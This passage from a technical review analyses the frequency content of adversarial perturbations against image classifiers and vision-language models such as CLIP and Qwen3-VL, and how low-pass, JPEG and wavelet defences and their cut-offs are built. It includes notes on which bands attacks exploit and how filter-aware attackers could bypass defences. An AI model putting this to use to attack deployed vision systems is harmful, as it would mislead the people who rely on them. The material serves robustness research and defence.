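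A perturbation with a flat spectrum, like Gaussian noise, is "high-frequency" only by comparison with a photograph. In a photograph 32 pixels wide, frequencies up to 4 cycles per picture hold half of the energy if power falls as $1/f^2$, and 80% if it falls as $1/f^3$. A flat perturbation has about 6% of its energy in that range, because the range contains about 6% of the coefficients. These figures exclude the average brightness and the corners of the frequency plane.

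The sign step in $\ell_\infty$ PGD may cause some of the flatness in the perturbation's spectrum. A classifier whose sensitivity rises or falls gently with frequency could therefore still produce a perturbation that looks almost white.

Zhang, Jung and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components*, plotted the same contrast as a running total. They added up the energy of all coefficients inside a square around frequency zero,

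$$E(r) = \sum_{i=-r}^{r} \sum_{j=-r}^{r} |\hat{x}_{i,j}|^2,$$

and watched how fast the total grew as the square widened. They did this for 5,000 pictures from the Alibaba Adversarial AI Challenge, a contest on e-commerce images in 110 classes, and for PGD perturbations of the same pictures. The clean images had nearly all their energy inside a small square. The energy of the perturbations was close to uniform, and CIFAR-10 gave similar curves.

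These curves probably exaggerate the difference between the two spectra, because the sum includes the zero-frequency coefficient, which represents the picture's average brightness. If a picture's pixels have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, this coefficient holds 80% of the picture's energy. A perturbation has no comparable offset, since an attack pushes some pixels up and others down. Much of the early rise in the clean curve therefore comes from average brightness. Without this coefficient, the gap would narrow but remain wide, because the rest of the picture's spectrum still falls off as $1/f$.

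Adversarially trained models are hard to defend with a low-pass filter if the perturbations against them have spectra similar to those of the images. Every cut-off then removes similar shares of both, so the filter cannot separate them.

### Sensitivity to single waves

The other measurement uses no attack at all. Yin and colleagues added a single wave to each test image,

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

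where $U_{i,j}$ is a wave with frequency $(i,j)$ and an $\ell_2$ norm of one, $v$ sets its size and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. They recorded the error rate for each frequency and drew the results as a "Fourier heat map", with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

On CIFAR-10, with $v = 4$ and 1,000 test images, the ordinarily trained model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies and slightly increased them at the very lowest. Training on images with added Gaussian noise had the same two effects. A related test used random noise filtered to a chosen band and rescaled to a norm of 8. The ordinary model had less than half the error rate of the other two models when the noise was confined to the 3 × 3 lowest frequencies, but the other two did far better on high-frequency noise.

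Unlike the averaged spectrum, a heat map shows which frequencies disturb the model when a large, arbitrary wave is added to the picture. The waves are much larger than typical adversarial perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation within the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 cannot have an $\ell_2$ norm above 1.74. The waves are also not optimised, since their sign is random and their phase is the same for every picture. An attacker can choose the phase for each picture and combine many frequencies, so a frequency that looks safe on the map may still be vulnerable to attack.

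The ImageNet map, made with $v = 15.7$, also showed high sensitivity at all but the lowest frequencies. But it covers only the central 63 × 63 frequencies, which are about 8% of the coefficients of a 224 × 224 picture. It stops at 31 cycles per picture, while the highest frequency is 112. Most of the outer part of the map, which looks like high frequency, is well below the cut-off of a mild low-pass filter, so such a filter would leave the ordinary ImageNet model exposed to many of the waves that hurt it. Some of these waves brought accuracy below 30%, and larger ones, with a norm of 24, brought it below 10% while people could still recognise the pictures.

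### Differences between datasets

Much of the early work used CIFAR-10, and Maiya and colleagues suspected that this dataset had misled people. They compared it with ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 pixel images. During a PGD attack, they measured the gradient of the model's highest output score with respect to the perturbation, rather than the perturbation itself. They took the cosine transform of this gradient and averaged it over each validation set.

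For a normally trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gradients skewed towards high frequencies, and adversarial training moved them lower. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, they were at low to middle frequencies even without adversarial training, which only concentrated them further. The pattern was the same with VGG-16, with $\ell_2$ attacks, and with models trained on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet images. The result on shrunken images makes image size an unlikely explanation for the difference between the datasets.

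The published maps show which frequencies have larger gradients, but not how much larger. Maiya and colleagues drew them with histogram equalisation, which spreads the values evenly over the colour scale, preserving their order but not their sizes. They also treat the gradient's spectrum as proportional to the perturbation's. That is correct for a single $\ell_2$ step on a linear model, but not when the attack takes the sign of the gradient. This may be why their CIFAR-10 gradients are larger at high frequencies, while the CIFAR-10 perturbations of Yin and colleagues look flat.

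Their second experiment tested each frequency directly by keeping only that frequency of the gradient at each step of PGD, then taking the sign as usual. The model's accuracy under this attack shows how vulnerable it is at that frequency. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked better against the ordinary model and low-frequency ones against the adversarially trained model. On the two larger datasets, adversarial training made the models more robust at every frequency without changing the overall trend across frequencies. Repeating the test with AutoAttack on 16 wider bands gave the same trends, though the experimenters had to use slightly smaller budgets for the ordinary CIFAR-10 model.

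One weakness of this test is that the sign step leaks into other frequencies, so the success of an attack aimed at one low frequency is not due entirely to that frequency. Maiya and colleagues knew this and kept the sign step so that they could use AutoAttack. The leakage would tend to make low frequencies look more dangerous than they are, but it affects all three datasets, so it cannot easily explain why CIFAR-10 differs.

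A third experiment suggests a cause for the difference. The researchers trained models on images after randomly deleting some of the coefficients in one frequency band. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter (coefficients 0 to 15 of 64) lowered accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, about 10% on TinyImageNet and about 35% on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest quarter had almost no effect except on CIFAR-10. Evidently, a network can rely largely on the higher frequencies to classify CIFAR-10 images but not ImageNet images. If networks become sensitive to the frequencies they use, this would explain the observed difference in their gradients.

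Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) accepted that the dataset matters but argued in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* that the model does too. For each dataset they trained three ResNet-18 networks: one trained normally, one trained adversarially, and one trained only on low-pass filtered images. They attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 and averaged the spectra over 2,000 test images.

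The three networks gave clearly different perturbation spectra on the same test pictures. Adversarial training moved the perturbations towards low frequencies, as before. For the network trained on filtered pictures, the averaged spectra on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet showed a bright central square with visible edges, matching the square passband of the training filter. The perturbations were concentrated in the band that the network relied on, as the linear model predicts. This also fits the claim of Maiya and colleagues fairly well, because filtering the training pictures amounts to changing the dataset. Adversarial training is better evidence that the spectrum can change while the underlying pictures stay the same.

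Huang and colleagues then measured the effect of a perturbation's low and high frequencies separately from their energy. They computed ordinary perturbations, filtered them to keep only the lowest or only the highest frequencies, and added the result to clean images. When both filters kept the same number of coefficients, the high-frequency part did more damage on CIFAR-10, and the low-frequency part did more on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. On TinyImageNet, nearly all the effect came from the low frequencies. Heat maps of the same networks also showed much greater sensitivity there to low-frequency waves than to high-frequency ones.

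CIFAR-100 consists of small photographs much like those in CIFAR-10, but sorted into 100 classes instead of ten. The spectra of the images are therefore unlikely to explain why low frequencies do more damage on one dataset and high frequencies do more on the other. The task, or what the network learned to solve it, seems to matter more.

### Where the bands begin and end

Part of the disagreement in this literature is about words. The share of white noise that a study would call "high" depends only on where the study draws the line:

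| Study | Range above the line | Share of white noise in that range |
|---|---|---|
| Maiya and colleagues | Coefficients 33 to 63 of 64 | 48% |
| Yin and colleagues, for image corruptions | The highest 27 × 27 of 32 × 32 coefficients | 71% |
| Huang and colleagues, for low-pass training on CIFAR | All but the lowest 16 × 16 of 32 × 32 coefficients | 75% |

A perturbation with a flat spectrum, such as white noise, would have half its energy at high frequencies under the first definition and three-quarters under the last. A statement that most of a perturbation's energy is at high frequencies therefore means little unless it is compared with the share for white noise under the same definition.

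In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) measured how much attacks change each frequency band of an image. They used wavelet packets, which split a signal into a low half (a) and a high half (d), keep every second coefficient of each, and then split both halves again. Three rounds give eight bands, named from aaa to ddd. They attacked 1,000 pictures from each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with FGSM and PGD, on several architectures, and computed the cosine similarity between the clean and the attacked picture within each band. A similarity of 1 means the attack did not change the band's pattern, and lower values mean larger changes.

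After one split, the high half had changed more, as is familiar, with an average similarity of 0.783 against 0.999 in the low half. After three splits, the most changed bands were "daa" (0.647) and "dad" (0.692). Zhang, Zeng and colleagues read these names from right to left, which makes "daa" the upper part of a low band. They inferred that perturbations are mainly in the high-frequency components of low-frequency bands and called this counterintuitive. In the paper's conclusion, however, they describe the location as the lower-frequency components of high-frequency bands.

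The published averages fit the second wording. If a perturbation is roughly unrelated to the picture, the similarity in a band should lie between the similarities in its two halves. The high band "d" scored 0.783, which is between the scores of its halves if the labels are read from left to right ("da" at 0.676 and "dd" at 0.823), but below both if they are read from right to left ("ad" at 0.927 and "dd" at 0.823). Every other split in the averages also fits the left-to-right reading.

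There is a further twist. Keeping every second coefficient reverses the order of frequencies inside a high band. The signal $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, for example, has the highest possible frequency, and every second entry of it gives the constant $(1, 1)$. The "low" part of a high band thus contains the highest frequencies of the original picture. With the names read from left to right and the reversals undone, the eight bands line up as follows:

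| Band, from lowest to highest frequency | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| aaa | 0.9996 |
| aad | 0.971 |
| add | 0.939 |
| ada | 0.899 |
| dda | 0.851 |
| ddd | 0.770 |
| dad | 0.692 |
| daa | 0.647 |

With this reordering, the similarity falls at every step. The order is inferred from the numbers, but such a consistent fall would be an unlikely coincidence if the order were wrong. If it is right, the study agrees with the others, and the surprising location came from the labels.

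Cosine similarity compares the perturbation with the picture in each band, rather than measuring the perturbation's energy alone. If the perturbation is unrelated to the picture, a similarity of $s$ means that the ratio of the perturbation's energy to the picture's is about $1/s^2 - 1$. On that assumption, the perturbation has about 1.4 times the picture's energy in the highest band and less than a thousandth of it in the lowest. Natural images have much less energy at high frequencies than at low ones, so a perturbation with a flat spectrum would give the same kind of slope. These results therefore do not conflict with the averaged spectra of Yin and colleagues.

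The same paper gives some direct evidence that the most changed bands need not be the most useful to an attacker. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues built a black-box attack that changes wavelet coefficients in chosen bands and queries the model after each change. When it changed only the lowest-frequency band, it fooled a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 on 95.5% of images. When it changed only one of the two bands with the lowest similarity, it succeeded on 63.7% for one band and 82.2% for the other.

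Few of the findings in these studies conflict. Perturbations for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have spectra that are flat or weighted somewhat toward high frequencies, networks trained on larger images are more vulnerable at low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training shifts perturbations toward lower frequencies. The papers summarise these findings in conflicting ways because some compare a perturbation with white noise and others compare it with a photograph.

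### Vision-language models

Newer measurements cover models that process images and text together. CLIP, one of the most widely used, turns images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings and classifies an image by finding the caption with the closest embedding. Many chatbots that accept images use CLIP or a similar network to process them.

In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP's frequency response as groundwork for a defence. They passed 1,000 ImageNet pictures through low-pass filters with lower and lower cut-offs and measured how far the embeddings moved. The embeddings of clean pictures and of pictures with Gaussian noise changed slowly, while those of pictures attacked with PGD or AutoAttack changed abruptly, even at a perturbation budget of 1/255. These attacks therefore depended on frequencies that the filter removed, as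 expected of perturbations computed without the filter.

They then measured the gradient of the loss with respect to the amplitude at each frequency and found large values well into the middle and high frequencies. In a separate test, they restricted PGD to one frequency band at a time and used it to move the embedding as far as possible. Attacks at the lowest frequencies (0 to 30) moved it little, especially at budgets below 4/255, while attacks at middle and high frequencies moved it a lot. A low-frequency attack needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255, and at that size it left visible wavy patterns on the image.

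For four versions of CLIP, Nie and colleagues also report how the gradient's energy divides between low frequencies and the rest:

| CLIP version | Low | Middle and high |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 9.8% | 90.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 11.0% | 89.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | 5.2% | 94.8% |

They describe this as a concentration in the middle and high frequencies, but white noise would look much the same. If "low" means within a radius of 40 of frequency zero, the radius they use in their defence, then low frequencies make up 10.0% of the coefficients of a 224-pixel picture and 4.5% of those of a 336-pixel one. The measured shares are close to these and change with picture size in a similar way. On that assumption, the spectrum of CLIP's gradient is roughly flat, with slightly more energy at low frequencies than a flat spectrum would have.

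Low-frequency attacks are inefficient even when the gradient has a flat spectrum. In the linear model, an attack confined to a band with 11% of the gradient's energy does $\sqrt{0.11}$, or about a third, of the damage of an unrestricted attack, so it needs about three times the budget to match it. The measured factor of eight is larger, perhaps because the low band in that experiment was narrower or because CLIP is far from linear at 16/255.

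Nie and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason: the direction that strengthens an attack opposes the direction that keeps it at low frequencies. They start from a penalty on the difference between the embeddings of a picture and its smoothed copy, approximate the network as linear, and assume that the attack is already high-frequency. The conflict between the two directions is then $-\|JP\delta\|^2$, where $P$ keeps the high frequencies of the perturbation $\delta$ and $J$ is the network's linear response. This is negative for any perturbation whose high frequencies affect the embedding. The result confirms that lowering the penalty would weaken an attack that is already high-frequency, but it doesn't explain why an attack should be high-frequency.

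*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the CLIP results. The researchers tested vision-language models that answer questions about pictures, mainly with SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions. PGD at 8/255 succeeded more than 79% of the time whether unrestricted, confined to low frequencies or confined to high ones. Random high-frequency noise changed the answers about as often as random low-frequency noise. Removing frequencies step by step gradually weakened the models' preference for their chosen answers, and the effect did not depend on any single band. The researchers concluded that these models need low and high frequencies to fit together.

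The perturbation budget can explain much of the difference. On CLIP, ten steps of unrestricted PGD at 1/255 cut the average accuracy over 16 datasets from 63.6% to about 1%. If a low-frequency attack needs eight times the budget of a high-frequency one, then at 8/255 it is as strong as a high-frequency attack at 1/255, which may already be enough to change most answers. The high-frequency attack at 8/255 is far stronger than it needs to be, but its success rate doesn't reflect the excess. Two attacks that differ greatly in efficiency can therefore have nearly the same success rate at large budgets, and the difference appears only at small budgets, where Nie and colleagues found it.

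They also measured success differently. The distance an embedding moves is continuous and keeps growing after the label has changed, whereas a multiple-choice answer either changes or does not. Many of the answers in SEED-Bench were easy to change, so even an inefficient attack can often succeed. Wani and colleagues found that rotating the picture by 30 degrees changed 12.2% of the answers from Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest Qwen model in the study. For 37.6% of the pictures, the answer changed under at least one of their mild alterations, which also included small shifts, rescaling and printed text.

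The models also differ. CLIP compares a picture with captions, whereas Qwen3-VL, Gemma and LLaVA pass the image through a large language model before they answer. Nie and colleagues say that the image encoder of the related Qwen2.5-VL follows the same trend as CLIP, but their evidence is that their defence works on it, which is less direct than a measured spectrum. An experiment that tested both kinds of model over a range of budgets, with the same frequency bands and measure of success, would show how much each explanation contributes. At present the budget looks like the most important explanation, since it would produce the apparent conflict even if the models had identical spectra.

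### Attacks outside the measurements

All the perturbation spectra above come from particular attacks, mostly PGD with no constraint on frequency. Yin and colleagues warned that describing the statistics of adversarial perturbations is "not a well defined problem", because they depend on how the attacker builds the perturbation. An attacker can usually produce a different spectrum, but doing so requires a larger perturbation budget or makes the perturbation more visible.

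Averaging PGD spectra, however many, would not reveal attacks like the colour attack that Nie and colleagues used to test the limits of their assumption. That attack leaves fine detail unchanged and adjusts the colour curves of the whole picture, much as photo-editing software does, with no $\ell_\infty$ budget. It reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 63.9% to 2.2%, and its effect survived low-pass filtering.

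The sensitivity maps are somewhat more informative because they describe the model rather than one attacker's choices. They can still mislead readers who mistake a weak response for no response. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the low band holds only about 11% of the gradient's energy, but in the linear model a filter-aware attack confined to that band would still do about a third of the unfiltered damage.

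## How a low-pass defence is built and how the cut-off is chosen

The basic filter multiplies a picture's spectrum by a mask, one colour channel at a time, and transforms the result back. The mask must have equal entries for opposite frequencies, $(u,v)$ and $(-u,-v)$, or the output would contain imaginary numbers. Most transform routines put frequency zero in a corner of the grid, so programs usually shift it to the centre before applying the mask and shift it back afterwards.

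Filtering an $M \times N$ image takes on the order of $MN \log M$ steps, according to Zhang, Jung and Liang, and in practice it runs faster than one convolutional layer. Every step is linear, so gradients pass through the filter exactly. A developer can therefore train a classifier with the filter in place, and an attacker who knows about the filter can compute gradients through it just as easily.

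### The shape of the mask

Let $r$ be the distance of a coefficient from frequency zero and $r_0$ the cut-off. *Fourier ring correlation simplifies image restoration in fluorescence microscopy* gives the usual formulas for a sharp disc, a Gaussian and a Butterworth mask:

$$M_{\text{disc}} = \begin{cases} 1 & r < r_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad M_{\text{Gauss}} = e^{-r^2/2r_0^2} \qquad M_{\text{Butter}} = \frac{1}{1 + (r/r_0)^{2n}}$$

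The order $n$ of the Butterworth mask sets how steeply it falls, and a very high order approaches the disc. With the same cut-off, the masks multiply amplitudes by these numbers:

| Mask | At half the cut-off | At the cut-off | At twice the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | jumps from 1 to 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Butterworth, $n = 2$ | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

Some defences use a square instead of a disc, among them the filter of Zhang, Jung and Liang and the one in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021). A square that reaches $r_0$ in each direction contains about 27% more coefficients than the disc of radius $r_0$.

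Authors also define the cut-off differently, so two papers can report the same cut-off for filters of noticeably different strength. The Gaussian mask in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* reduces amplitudes at the cut-off to 0.607 of their value, as in the table. Bu, Huang and Cui (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, put the factor of two inside the square, so their Gaussian reduces them only to 0.78. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, apply the Butterworth formula to power, which makes the amplitude at the cut-off 0.71 instead of 0.50.

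The sharp masks have a side effect called ringing. By the convolution theorem, multiplying a spectrum by a mask is the same as convolving the picture with the mask's inverse transform. In one dimension, a sharp cut-off at frequency $f_c$ corresponds to the kernel

$$\psi(x) = 2f_c \, \mathrm{sinc}(2f_c x), \qquad \mathrm{sinc}(x) = \frac{\sin \pi x}{\pi x}.$$

This kernel alternates between positive and negative values and decays slowly, so filtering adds ripples on both sides of every sharp edge in the image. The first ripple overshoots by about 9% of the brightness difference across the edge. Raising the cut-off moves the ripples closer to the edge but hardly reduces their height. An edge between brightness 50 and brightness 200 overshoots by about 13 levels, more than the eight levels that an attack at 8/255 may add to a pixel.

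A Gaussian mask causes no ringing because its inverse transform is another Gaussian, which is never negative. But it never fully excludes any frequency, as *Effects of Spatial Frequency Filtering Choices on the Perception of Filtered Images* points out. Engineers often compromise by multiplying the sinc kernel by a window that brings it to zero within a few pixels. A shorter kernel lets more high-frequency content through, and the Kaiser window used in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) has an explicit setting for this trade-off.

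There is some evidence that ringing affects robustness. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, compared sharp and smoothed masks in the network layers that halve the resolution. They trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and attacked them with APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack. The smoothed mask scored higher than the sharp one in all four, by 0.6 to 4.9 percentage points, though only the largest gap clearly exceeded the spread between training runs. The attack must have been weak, since unmodified networks kept about 70% accuracy under it. The masked networks were also trained with the masks in place, and ripples might do more harm to a classifier if they first appear at test time.

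### Blurring, medians and downsampling

The familiar Gaussian blur is a Gaussian mask computed in pixel space. A blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels, in a picture $N$ pixels wide, has the cut-off

$$r_0 = \frac{N}{2\pi\sigma}.$$

For a picture 224 pixels wide, a blur of one pixel gives a cut-off of about 36 cycles per picture. Repeating a blur multiplies its frequency mask by itself. *NCIS* (2021) examines repeated smoothing with small kernels. Seven passes of a blur have the same effect as one blur $\sqrt{7}$ (about 2.6) times as wide.

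*Search Space of Adversarial Perturbations against Image Filters* (2020) names the Gaussian and the median filter as the most common image filters. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. With a neighbourhood of three, it removes the isolated spike in $(0, 0, 10, 0, 0)$ but leaves the step in $(0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10)$ unchanged, although both contain high frequencies. No mask can do this, because applying a mask is a linear operation and taking a median is not. For example, the median of $(0, 5, 10)$ is 5, and adding the perturbation $(6, 0, 0)$ raises it to 6, even though the median of the perturbation alone is 0. The bilateral filter, which *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) combines with random noise, is also nonlinear because it gives more weight to neighbours of similar brightness. The passband calculations for linear filters do not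 apply to nonlinear filters like these.

Downsampling is a linear operation that convolves the picture with a kernel and then keeps every nth pixel. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) explains that the kernel must widen as the picture shrinks. Otherwise, frequencies too high for the smaller picture reappear in it as low ones, an error called aliasing. Resizing with too narrow a kernel could therefore move a high-frequency perturbation into the passband instead of removing it.

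### JPEG as a frequency-dependent quantiser

JPEG first converts the picture from red, green and blue to one brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually shrinks the colour channels. After the cosine transform of each 8 × 8 block, it divides each of the 64 coefficients $c$ by a step size $q$ from a table and rounds to the nearest whole number. On opening the file, the decoder multiplies by $q$ again and gets

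$$\hat{c} = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(c/q).$$

JPEG's rounding steps are larger for higher frequencies. The example table in the JPEG standard has a step of 16 for the lowest-frequency brightness coefficient and 99 for the highest. Shaham and colleagues compressed their pictures at quality 23, which raises these steps to about 35 and 215 in the most widely used software. At that setting, JPEG sets the highest-frequency coefficient to zero if its magnitude is below about 107.

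Suppose JPEG quantises a coefficient with a step of 20 and the attack adds 4 to it. If the clean value is 43, then 43/20 = 2.15 rounds to 2 and the decoder returns 40. The attacked value, 47, also becomes 40, so JPEG has erased the perturbation. If the clean value is 49, it still becomes 40, but the attacked value, 53, gives 2.65, which rounds to 3 and becomes 60, so the perturbation has grown from 4 to 20.

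These cases average out when the coefficients are large. If clean values are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, a perturbation of 4 crosses a boundary one time in five and then becomes 20, so its average is still 4. In the linear model, rounding such coefficients leaves the expected damage unchanged and raises the perturbation's average energy fivefold. JPEG only reliably removes a perturbation where the clean coefficient is close to a multiple of the step. In natural images that mostly happens at high frequencies, where most coefficients are small and the steps are large, so both the clean and the attacked value round to zero. At those frequencies JPEG behaves like a low-pass filter, deleting image content along with the perturbation.

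Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) write in *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* that JPEG compression leaves the low-frequency part of a perturbation in place, and that removing it takes compression so harsh that the classifier can no longer recognise the object.

In *Feature Distillation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) worked out how to design a quantisation table against attacks. If no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no coefficient of a block changes by more than $8\varepsilon$. Rounding with any step above $16\varepsilon$ is therefore guaranteed to remove the perturbation, provided that the clean coefficient is already an exact multiple of the step. To meet this condition, they proposed that the camera quantise the picture before an attacker can reach it, using the same steps as the defence. In the example, the camera would store 49 as 40, the attack would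 raise it to 44, and rounding would return it to 40.

At a budget of 8/255, the guarantee needs steps above 128. Liu and colleagues used much smaller steps, 20 for the 15 coefficients that vary most in clean images and 30 for the others. These guarantee removal only up to budgets of about 1.25/255 and 1.9/255, respectively. They can still work at larger budgets, because $8\varepsilon$ is the worst case and the coefficients of a flat perturbation are typically around $\varepsilon$. However, an attacker can make the coefficients larger than this. Liu and colleagues needed much larger steps to remove perturbations from the $\ell_0$ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which changes very few pixels by large amounts.

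### Soft-thresholding

Wavelets are short, localised waves, so a wavelet coefficient measures detail of a certain size at a certain place. Soft-thresholding shrinks every coefficient towards zero by a threshold $t$ and deletes those smaller than $t$:

$$\eta(c) = \mathrm{sgn}(c)\,\max(0, |c| - t), \qquad t = \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $n$ is the number of samples. The largest of $n$ random Gaussian values is usually a little below $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, so this threshold removes almost all coefficients that contain only noise. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, the threshold is about $4.7\sigma$.

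Soft-thresholding keeps strong high-frequency detail and removes weak detail. With a threshold of 10, it changes a coefficient of 4 to 0 and one of 80 to 70. The larger coefficient may belong to a sharp edge, which a low-pass filter would blur. To keep such detail, Shaham and colleagues used soft-thresholding alongside their low-pass filter, and it reduced accuracy on clean pictures less than the filter did.

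Wavelet soft thresholding is less suited to adversarial perturbations than to the random noise for which Donoho and Johnstone designed it in 1994. With a threshold of 10, an attack that raises a coefficient from 80 to 84 raises the output from 70 to 74, so the perturbation passes at full strength. An attacker who knows about the threshold can therefore put the perturbation on edges and textures, where the image's own coefficients are large.

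### A worked example

Take a picture of 224 × 224 pixels and a disc mask with a radius of 40. The highest frequency in each direction is 112 cycles per picture. We count frequencies from 1 to 112, which leaves out the average brightness and the corners of the spectrum. Under the $1/f^2$ law, the energy up to radius $r$ grows as $\ln r$, so the filter keeps

$$\frac{\ln 40}{\ln 112} = 78\%$$

of the picture's contrast energy. The energy of a flat perturbation grows with the area of the disc, and the filter keeps

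$$\frac{40^2 - 1}{112^2 - 1} = 13\%$$

of it. The ratio of picture energy to perturbation energy improves by a factor of 6.1, or about 8 decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor). Other radii give:

| Radius | Contrast energy kept | Flat perturbation kept | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 0.8% | 18 dB |
| 20 | 63% | 3% | 13 dB |
| 40 | 78% | 13% | 8 dB |
| 80 | 93% | 51% | 3 dB |

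If a perturbation is confined to the disc, the filter removes only picture content. The picture loses 22% of its contrast energy, which makes the ratio about 1 decibel worse.

A filter that keeps 78% of the energy may not keep 78% of the accuracy, because a classifier does not weigh frequencies by their energy. The fur or feathers that distinguish two similar classes may hold very little of it. In the MobileNet tests of Zhang, Luo and colleagues, the cut-off of 25 would keep about 68% of the contrast energy under the $1/f^2$ law, yet the ordinary pretrained model classified fewer than a third of the filtered pictures correctly.

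### Choosing the cut-off

The simplest rule sets the cut-off to keep a fixed share of the energy of clean images, such as 95%. It requires no attacked images, but it relies on the assumptions that energy measures usefulness and that perturbations lie mostly above the cut-off. The result also depends heavily on whether average brightness is counted as part of the energy. Suppose brightness accounts for 80% of a picture's total energy and the rest follows the $1/f^2$ law up to 112 cycles. A radius of 34 cycles then keeps 95% of the total energy, but if brightness is excluded, keeping 95% of the remaining contrast energy requires a radius of 88.

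A second approach is to compare the power of the signal with that of measured perturbations. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues did this for radio signals, then chose the final cut-off by accuracy. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) uses the same idea to decide how JPEG should treat each coefficient. It ranks the 64 coefficients by how much perturbation they carry relative to the image, then divides them into a band with relatively more image content and a band with relatively more perturbation. This approach assumes that future attacks will have the same spectrum as the measured ones.

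The ratio alone cannot fix a cut-off, because in the worked example it keeps improving as the radius shrinks. One could instead minimise the average squared error of the pixels. If $S$ is the image's power at a frequency and $N$ the perturbation's, and the two are unrelated, the best mask is the Wiener filter, $M = S/(S+N)$. With $S$ proportional to $1/f^2$ and $N$ flat, it becomes

$$M = \frac{1}{1 + (f/f_0)^2},$$

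a Butterworth mask of order 1 whose cut-off $f_0$ is the frequency where the two powers are equal.

For a 224-pixel picture with a pixel standard deviation of a quarter of the brightness range, and a flat perturbation that moves every pixel by 8/255, $f_0$ is above 300. This is far above the highest frequency in the picture, so the best filter in this sense would hardly change the picture. With a $1/f^3$ law, $f_0$ drops to about 80. Adversarial perturbations are so small that removing them often makes the pixels less accurate overall. A denoiser tuned to restore the picture faithfully may therefore do little to protect the classifier.

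Most developers simply try many cut-offs on validation images. Ziyadinov and Tereshonok (2023), in *Low-Pass Image Filtering to Achieve Adversarial Robustness*, did this with Gaussian blur and FGSM, running 441 combinations of blur size and attack strength for each pairing of network and dataset. Stronger attacks needed wider blurs, and the best size also depended on the data and the network. They chose the size with the highest accuracy summed over all strengths,

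$$\sigma_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_\sigma \sum_{I=0}^{I_{\max}} P(\sigma, I),$$

where $P$ is the accuracy with blur size $\sigma$ and attack strength $I$. The answer depends on $I_{\max}$, since including stronger attacks favours wider blurs. The strengths for which they report accuracies are 5% to 20% of the brightness range, all above the usual 8/255, which is about 3%.

The paper's best filter sizes were 7% to 10% of the picture's size. It equates filter size with standard deviation in one place, but a standard deviation of 7% would put the cut-off near 2 cycles per picture. A network seems unlikely to reach the reported 78% on attacked ImageNet pictures with a cut-off that low, so the percentages probably refer to the width of the whole kernel.

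Accuracy on filtered attacked images depends on how much of the perturbation and how much image content the filter removes. To separate these effects, *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) combines the low frequencies of the attacked image with the high frequencies of the clean one. The merged image is the clean image plus the part of the perturbation that a low-pass filter would keep, so any error the model makes on it but not on the clean image comes from that part of the perturbation.

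A designer can also use labelled data to choose which frequencies to keep. Mertzanis, Tömen and colleagues, in *Can object-specific frequency information from labeled data improve a CNN's robustness*, set the passband for a wheat detector from the average frequency inside the labelled boxes around the wheat heads. Their filter did barely better than a low-pass filter tuned by trial and error, even though they retrained the detector for the label-based filter and not for the simple one. They tested both on random noise, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the filters would perform against attacks.

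Finally, the cut-off can be learned during training. Gradient descent cannot adjust the radius of a disc mask, because a small change in radius usually leaves the mask unchanged and occasionally adds or removes a whole coefficient. A Gaussian mask avoids this problem because it varies smoothly with its cut-off. High frequencies help classification, so training on clean images alone would probably raise the cut-off. The training data therefore has to include adversarial examples.

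Bu and colleagues compared these options in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, filtering the network's feature maps instead of its input. One version lowered the cut-off linearly from $S/2$ to $S/8$ during training, where $S$ is the length of the spectrum, so that the network could learn from all frequencies at first. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.0% with this schedule, 49.0% with a learned cut-off and 49.1% to 50.1% with fixed cut-offs. Learning the cut-off therefore brought no gain, and the schedule's main benefit was a slightly better balance between clean and robust accuracy.

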